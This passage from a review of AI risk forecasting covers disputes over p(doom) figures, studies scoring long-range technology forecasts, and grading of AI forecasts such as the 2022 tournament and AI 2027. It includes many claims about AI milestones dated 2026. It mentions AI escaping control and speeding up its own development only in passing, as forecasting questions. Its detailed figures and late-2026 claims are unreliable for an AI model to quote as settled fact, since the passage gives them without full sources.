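Critics who draw the comparison with Pascal have a point, because people may choose a probability between 1 and 10 per cent out of habit. In an example from titotal, someone who knows nothing about volcanoes wants to sound humble and gives a 5 per cent chance of a caldera-forming eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A forecaster who rejects the comparison therefore has to explain why the risk is 5 per cent and not a thousandth of that.

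### Hickman's defence of probabilities

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) answered the essay a month later. Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argued that everyone who discusses policy makes predictions, and that words such as "negligible" only hide them. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what expressions of likelihood meant, the officers interpreted the same words very differently.

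Giving a probability as a number does not entirely remove the ambiguity of words like "optimist". Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They would have reserved the word for figures about a thousand times lower. But because Khan gave a number, people could see this disagreement, which the word "optimist" alone would have hidden.

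Hickman also argues that numbers help people find out why they disagree. Suppose one person puts p(doom) at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives that attack a 1 per cent chance and would raise p(doom) to one in a thousand if it happened. The pessimist gives it an 80 per cent chance and would move only to 10.2 per cent. They can now watch for an event that should bring their views closer.

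The example contains a mistake that strengthens the case for using numbers, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "extremely unlikely". A person who gives the attack a 1 per cent chance, and doom a one-in-a-thousand chance after it, must put the overall chance of doom at no less than 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The sceptic's stated figure is at least ten times too low.

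Hickman argues that forecasts can be useful without an obvious reference class, and cites Metaculus's question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January 2022 and 70 per cent by 11 February. Several commentators wrote during this period that Russia probably would not invade, but it did on 24 February.

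Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of geopolitical events and recommend forecasting AI milestones. Hickman thinks people who keep predicting AI progress correctly probably understand what drives it. That is a reason to trust their forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, but nobody has a record of predicting whether a far more capable system would escape control and kill everyone. Hickman's defence therefore supports using probabilities to compare views and identify warning signs more than it supports any particular p(doom). Hickman also considers the exact figures less important than agreeing on what would count as an unacceptable risk.

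### Uncertainty about low estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters may overestimate the danger. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons for underestimation, arguing that campaigners who use high estimates to justify limits on freedom have to defend those estimates. The same scrutiny would apply to anyone who demanded restrictions on the basis of low estimates.

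That is a reasonable rule about who has to produce an argument, but it gives no evidence that the risk is low. Aryeh Englander made this objection in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog where the essay appeared. Englander asked how the essay could state that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk. That statement is also a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor left the argument for it to a later essay. The objection applies less to their preference for policies that would help even if the danger were negligible, though Englander replied that the policies should also help if the danger is high.

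*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle" to AI and concludes that governments may regulate against a catastrophic worst case without conclusive evidence. Sunstein also wants them to choose the cheapest ways of reducing the risk, so high stakes alone don't justify a restriction. Who should bear the burden of proof depends largely on irreversibility, since a government can usually repeal an unnecessary rule, although companies and users may lose years of benefits first.

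Another reader of the essay noticed a problem that affects high and low estimates alike. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it. Someone certain that they would succeed would put the chance of extinction near zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission on that basis. A low p(doom) may likewise be based on the assumption that governments will act, in which case it is no argument against acting. A single p(doom) also cannot provide d, the amount by which a particular measure would change the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that when researchers cannot estimate the final probability precisely, they can still ask which assumptions matter most, what evidence would change the assessment and which measures would work under many conditions.

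### Reporting confidence beside a probability

Intelligence agencies have long had to advise leaders on events that nobody can estimate well. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that an adviser should report more than a probability. The president or minister also needs to know three things about it:

- how far the estimate rests on evidence about the case, as opposed to the analyst's prior assumptions
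- how widely reasonable analysts disagree
- how much the estimate is likely to change with further study

Under standard decision theory, a 5 per cent probability of catastrophe leads to the same choice whether it is well supported or a guess. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue, however, that the quality of the evidence affects whether an action is legitimate, and that the prospect of learning more affects when to take it.

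Two decisions by American presidents illustrate this. In 2007, analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme, but they could not find the rest of the programme and reported low confidence. President Bush decided not to bomb it. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so the United States could afford to keep watching. (Israel destroyed it later that year.)

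In 2011, advisers were much less sure that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Friedman said in KUNC's radio interview *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) that their estimates ranged from 40 to 95 per cent. But after months of surveillance they had no practical way to learn more, and bin Laden might leave at any time, so President Obama ordered the raid. The United States thus acted on a weaker estimate than the one on which it had held back, and both decisions were defensible.

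Officials appear able to use these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals short scenarios, such as a hostage rescue with a 60 or 75 per cent chance that the hostages were in the building. They varied the descriptions of the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the prospect of learning more, and each affected how the officials judged the decision. But a survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a real crisis. A larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), analysed more than 60,000 judgements by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

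Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser's framework in support of their position because estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have little evidence behind them and vary enormously. A minister who was told this, along with the medians of 3 and 0.38 per cent, would be better informed than someone who heard only one number or none. The framework therefore supports reporting the estimates with their weaknesses, and does not require officials to ignore them.

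The case for acting now also depends on whether waiting would help. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about the risk of extinction from AI. If they were right, a government would learn little by delaying, which weakens the case for waiting. But Kapoor's later tests of whether AI can do open-ended research show that some of the relevant evidence can be gathered. Bush could wait for more evidence about the Syrian reactor because analysts agreed it was years from being dangerous, but forecasters have not reached that agreement about AI.

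## How long-range technology forecasts have performed

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest on judgement, so it helps to know how well people have predicted the distant future before. Researchers have checked several hundred forecasts made ten or more years ahead against what happened. One study found that 14 per cent succeeded, and another gave its forecasts an average score of 76 per cent. Much of that difference comes from how each study defined success.

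### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Staff at the funder Open Philanthropy make long-range forecasts when deciding on grants and wanted to know how far to rely on them. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined past forecasting exercises to find out and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

Some old forecasts are easy to check. In 1972, forecasters expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, up from about 327 in 1972, so they overestimated the rise by roughly a quarter. But a 1964 forecast that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000 is too vague to score. It was wrong if it meant one vaccine against everything, but right if it meant widely available vaccines against several common diseases.

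Even numerical forecasts can be hard to check. In 1980, forecasters expected 400 cities to have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers who checked this had to estimate from figures for other years, and the count also depends on how city boundaries are drawn.

Most forecasters also did not say how confident they were, which makes their record hard to judge. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each a 50 per cent chance, but overconfident if they gave each 90 per cent. Few studies compare the forecasts with a baseline, such as extending the existing trend or polling educated people at the time, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasters did any better. Hardly anyone planned to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard. When one method did beat another, researchers could seldom show why, because nobody had assigned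 forecasters to methods at random. Muehlhauser also doubted that the old exercises had much in common with a funder's own forecasts, which staff write quickly and which often concern events that have never happened.

### What counts as coming true

The most famous list of long-range forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright had eight experts rate each one for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst). About 45 of the 100 averaged "Okay" or better. Satellite broadcasts to the home and widespread business use of computers were among the highest rated, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest.

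In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) found it hard to say whether 45 per cent was a good result for Kahn and Wiener's 100 main forecasts, since nobody had polled other experts in 1967. But Kahn and Wiener had clearly been overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also gave 25 less likely innovations odds as high as 5 to 1 in favour, or 83 per cent, so they presumably thought the main 100 were more likely than that. If they gave each of the 100 a 90 per cent chance and 45 happened, their Brier score was 0.45. Giving each a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25, which is much better.

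Military forecasters seem to have done well. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts written between 1991 and 2000, nearly all for 2020. One source was a novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored the forecasts, with at least four rating each one and partial credit for near misses. The average score was 0.76. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) presented this result to NATO as "76% or better" and recommended using long-term forecasts to guide NATO's research decisions.

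Kott and Perconti used a fairly generous test. A technology counted if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had proved a finished system in tests, put it on sale or used it experimentally. They didn't require adoption by an army because that often doesn't happen until there is a war, which is a matter of politics, and they wanted to judge the technology alone.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a much stricter test on about 300 forecasts. The predicted year could be off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did, even though the test allowed them a wider range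 of years.

Kott and Perconti's results are compatible with those of Fye and colleagues because the two studies define success differently. Kott and Perconti count a forecast as correct if the technology exists by the predicted date, while Fye and colleagues require it to arrive within about seven years of that date, either early or late. If somebody in 1996 predicted a guided mortar round for 2020 and a company began selling one in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success and Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure. People can often tell what engineers will manage to build within a few decades, but they are bad at predicting when. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the date. Events were as likely to come early as late.

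Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up that covered only long-range forecasts. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents on subjects such as population, energy and the economy. Forecasts based on trend analysis were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. Forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than ten-year forecasts, so accuracy may fall mainly in the first decade and then level off. But Mullins could verify only 435 of the forecasts and excluded the rest, and the ones that were easy to verify may also have been easier to get right.

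### Why computing was easier to predict

The most consistent finding is that people predict information technology better than other kinds. In Albright's study, about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Kott and Perconti's average accuracy score was 0.87 for sensing, command systems and cyberwarfare but 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Some of those forecasts were bound to fail because the sources contradicted each other. For example, one expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft by 2020 and another expected none.

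Albright thought the explanation was already visible in 1967. Computers were getting steadily better and cheaper, so a forecaster could extend the trend and ask what people would do with cheap computing, but no similar trend pointed towards human hibernation.

The computing industry also worked to fulfil a forecast about its own progress. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the prediction became known as Moore's law. Each new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software from many companies, and none of them wants to be ready long before the others. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what chips would require years ahead, so that suppliers could work to the same schedule. The software engineer Dan Luu, who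 followed the roadmaps at the time, recalls that chip companies raced to beat the predicted pace and for a while succeeded.

Moore's law was therefore partly a plan. Its success is good evidence that an industry can keep to a shared target, but weaker evidence that outsiders can predict how a technology they do not control will develop. The forecast helped bring about the progress it predicted, unlike a warning that prompts people to prevent what it describes.

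However, chip companies could keep to the schedule only while it was physically possible to make smaller transistors that worked. In the mid-2000s, as engineers had expected, shrinking transistors stopped making processors much faster. Luu notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extended the curve without studying how chips worked, had predicted that growth in computer performance would accelerate. A forecast that advanced AI is near could likewise attract money and researchers that help it come true, but only as far as the technology allows.

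### Slow changes in world politics

None of these studies scored probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, collected long-range probability forecasts in 1988 and 1997 and waited until 2022 for the last of them to come due. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

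The table compares their Brier scores with those of two baselines. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case the same probability of change, set to how often change actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Actual frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
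| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell with time, but even at 25 years specialists and generalists both beat the two baselines. This counts against the popular claim, often attributed to Tetlock's earlier work, that expert forecasts are worthless beyond about five years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than well-educated generalists. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 72 per cent to the changes that happened and 9 per cent to those that did not. Specialists in borders had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood science,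 whereas nobody has an equally good theory of why countries break up.

The evidence is limited, though. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they attributed whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history."

### Judges, baselines and remembered forecasts

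A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who scores the predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with an accuracy of 86 per cent, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu checked the same list and put the figure at 7 per cent. Luu also scored other people from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and the best scored 10 per cent.

People tend to remember forecasters who happened to be right. To avoid this bias, Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction, and paid Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction. Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 44 per cent right, Clarke 47 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent. On the predictions Arb rated difficult, the figures were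 48, 58 and 6 per cent. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their telephone screens, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

These scores are open to dispute as well. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. A reader of Karnofsky's LessWrong post pointed out that Arb had marked this wrong, although the first satellite flew in 1957. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used an AI model to rescore some of Asimov's predictions. The model's scores matched Arb's on seven out of ten and were generally harsher.

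Kott and Perconti's judges may have scored the forecasts too generously. The judges worked for the US Army, and Kott and Perconti were the chief scientist and the director of its research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that forecasts can guide research. The scores may still be right, but judges from outside the Army would have made them more convincing.

A high score also means little without a baseline. Kott and Perconti compare their result with a 30-year exercise on mental health care, in which 13 of 18 predictions (72 per cent) were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty. An informed person's quick guesses would be a fairer baseline, but no one recorded any at the start. Mullins found that long-range forecasts beat uninformed guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how the study modelled guessing.

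Finally, most of these studies score only the predictions people made, not the developments they missed. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten minor weapons but missed the one that decided a war would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation and warn that a country could suffer a catastrophic surprise from a technology it failed to anticipate.

### From incremental forecasts to endpoints

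Nearly all of these forecasts were incremental. They concerned satellites, mortar rounds, populations and borders, and most described one change in a world that otherwise stayed much the same. A transformative endpoint requires many changes at once and is defined partly by their effect on society. Kott and Perconti tested forecasts only up to the point of a working system, before the technology had begun to spread.

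*Futurism's Track Record*, an early review based on its author's impressions rather than a count, concludes that futurists have been far better than conventional opinion at foreseeing what would become technically possible. But they were often too optimistic about dates and, like everybody else, showed little ability to predict long-term social consequences. Forecasters have done better on information technologies than on physical ones. That is encouraging for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but less so for forecasts of an endpoint that would also transform factories, hospitals and armies.

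A few endpoint forecasts have passed their predicted dates, and they were too early. Vinge's thirty-year forecast for superhuman intelligence expired in 2023, and Joy's twenty-year forecast for molecular assemblers expired in 2020. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people could keep ahead of death. He said it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu puts the true figure at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

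Only endpoint forecasts with early dates can be checked so far, so their record doesn't show that endpoint forecasts always come too early. If superhuman AI arrives in 2035, a 1993 prediction that it would take about forty years will have been nearly right, but nobody can know that yet.

Karnofsky finds the science-fiction writers' record encouraging. They were mostly guessing off the cuff, yet two of the three got nearly half their predictions right. He expects researchers forecasting transformative AI to do better, because they have surveyed hundreds of experts, spent thousands of hours on the arguments and practised giving accurate probabilities. Even if they do no better than Asimov, or possibly Heinlein, he thinks their forecasts deserve to be taken seriously.

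This is a reasonable argument for paying attention, but it does not provide a probability. Asimov's 44 per cent is an average over the predictions he chose to make, many of them about gadgets, so it cannot be applied to a claim that AI will transform the world by a certain date. Extra effort also helps most when forecasters can learn from their mistakes, and someone who forecasts an endpoint may never get a second try.

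Tetlock and colleagues found another reason for caution when they asked forecasters about nuclear war in 1997. The proliferation experts gave it an average chance of 5 per cent within ten years, and the other forecasters gave it 13 per cent. No war broke out, so the experts scored better. If one had, they would have scored worse than the others, even though their reasoning and their record on other questions would have been the same. People with excellent records on ordinary questions may therefore score worst when a rare catastrophe happens, if they were more inclined than others to dismiss it. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the harsher logarithmic score for such events.

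Muehlhauser concluded in 2019, more cautiously than Karnofsky, that past forecasting exercises were too poorly designed to show whether long-range forecasting is possible. He proposed that Open Philanthropy keep attaching probabilities to its own long-range forecasts and check them as they came due. The first ten-year forecasts made after his article will come due in late 2029, after Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading company's programmers.

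## How forecasts about AI have performed

AI researchers began predicting human-level machines soon after their field was named. In 1958 two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat a reigning champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

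*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, and those that had already failed looked much like those whose dates were still in the future. An expert's estimate of "twenty years" was therefore very weak evidence of when human-level AI would arrive. But most of these predictions were single remarks without probabilities. More recently, forecasters have given probabilities for results due within a few years, and many of those forecasts can now be scored.

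### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They estimated the risk of human extinction and answered questions about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

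| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models raised all four scores together, so the results are closer to a single piece of evidence, favouring the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the questions were independent.

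The olympiad result also involved some luck. Google's and OpenAI's experimental models each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that those five were no harder than problems AI had already solved, while the sixth was much harder. The olympiad usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one. That luck might have turned an even chance of gold into a success, but it hardly justifies a forecast of 2.3 per cent.

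The experts were not better forecasters in general. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, where this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

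Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but not enough to beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a government that already has a reliable trend line needs a reason to prefer a panel's judgement.

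#### No link to long-run fears

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The experts' better results on AI questions therefore only weakly support their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, which was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. That could also explain why so few of the sceptics changed their minds.

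### Underestimating what AI can do

Other forecasters have made the same error on AI tests. Metaculus ran a prize tournament on questions set from 2019 onwards. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference. Prieto cautions that some of the measures had little to do with AI, such as the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

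Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress even after ChatGPT had made it obvious. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the panel's forecasts with events. Todd is a member of the panel and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had an interest in the answer, but he also scored his own mistakes. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, and expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

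The panel made a similar mistake about time horizons. A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

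Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how scores grow. After a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, people tend to expect a later rise from 10 to 12, but on a logarithmic curve the equivalent rise is from 10 to 20, which also doubles the score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability, driven by models trained to reason at length before answering.

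Almost everybody failed to predict how soon AI would solve major open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from a mathematics institute. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. In November 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems.

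### How the dates have moved

Researchers' dates for human-level AI have also moved sharply. A 2022 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2060, and the date was 2047 when the survey was repeated in 2023. But when the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two questions should have had similar answers, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the change in wording made a difference of 69 years, far more than the 13-year shift between the two surveys.

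The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from that spring. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

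It is easy to overlook that the experts' dates assume AGI will arrive at all. An expert who gives AGI an 80 per cent chance this century, and an even chance of coming by 2050 if it comes at all, gives it only a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Half the experts' conditional probability fell between 2039 and 2065. Without the condition, they would give AGI an even chance by a date in the late 2050s, based on interpolation between their figures. The survey also predates the mathematics results of the summer and autumn.

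People on the same panel expect large social effects sooner than those dates suggest. On a scale of technological importance from the forecaster Nate Silver, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, but they gave AGI only about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2039. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure is an average and the second a median, and some panellists may think that AI could transform society without meeting the definition of AGI. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as precise.

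The AGI question is also odd in asking whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers had already revised their first report after critics pointed out that it treated answers to a question about the panel's later opinion as ordinary probabilities.

Individual forecasters change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracked people who had made several forecasts and found that they generally moved their dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone of them who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. It is sensible to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, and a good forecaster's next revision should be impossible to predict. But a law passed in 2025 based on that year's forecasts would have looked too lax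 within months.

#### The argument in November 2026

In early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. AI can improve quickly there by trial and error because a computer can check a proof, and Patel thinks much AI research can be checked in a similar way.

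Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, and Erdil at around 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could greatly speed up its own development without more chips. If better AI finds ways to use the same chips more efficiently, the improved AI can find still more, and a decade of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect that. But they agreed that society needs a serious plan even at Erdil's probability, so their disagreement made little practical difference on that point.

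### Scoring *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo had some credibility before *AI 2027* because of his 2021 year-by-year forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader in 2025 could have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the intervening years. This assessment is not independent, since the blog's owner, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*.

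*AI 2027* was unusually easy to check because it contained many dated numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated how fast each measured quantity was moving compared with the scenario. They put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
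- It had the leading company earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- It had that company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real gap between the top American companies was more like zero to two months.
- It described AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, which was broadly right.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 measured predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75 per cent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they thought computing power was less informative about AI's abilities. They also found a mistake in their original graph of time horizons. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace on that graph but slightly ahead of the line their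 model should have produced.

By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent. Revenue then rose well above the scenario's forecast. Todd notes that the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. There are fewer outside checks of the scenario than there appear to be. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for example, was a joint project with the AI Futures Project.

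*Situational Awareness*, the other widely read forecast, has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of its major predictions in mid-2026 and found three on track, one clearly wrong and four too early to judge. The wrong one was Aschenbrenner's prediction that open models would fall far behind. That error matters for a strategy that depends on keeping AI from rivals.

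#### The November revision

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project concluded that one part of the scenario had been too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario had placed five months later. They all now thought it likely that AI would replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

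Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. They were right to change their forecast to fit the new evidence, but such a bad failure is also a reason to doubt the model's new dates.

A new training method could also explain the evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason. Nobody credited that to AI doing the research, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025, possibly because the company adopted the same training method later. If so, Anthropic's speed-up would be a one-time increase and would not necessarily keep growing as its AI improved. METR would not have been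 surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times.

### Scoring the normal-technology view

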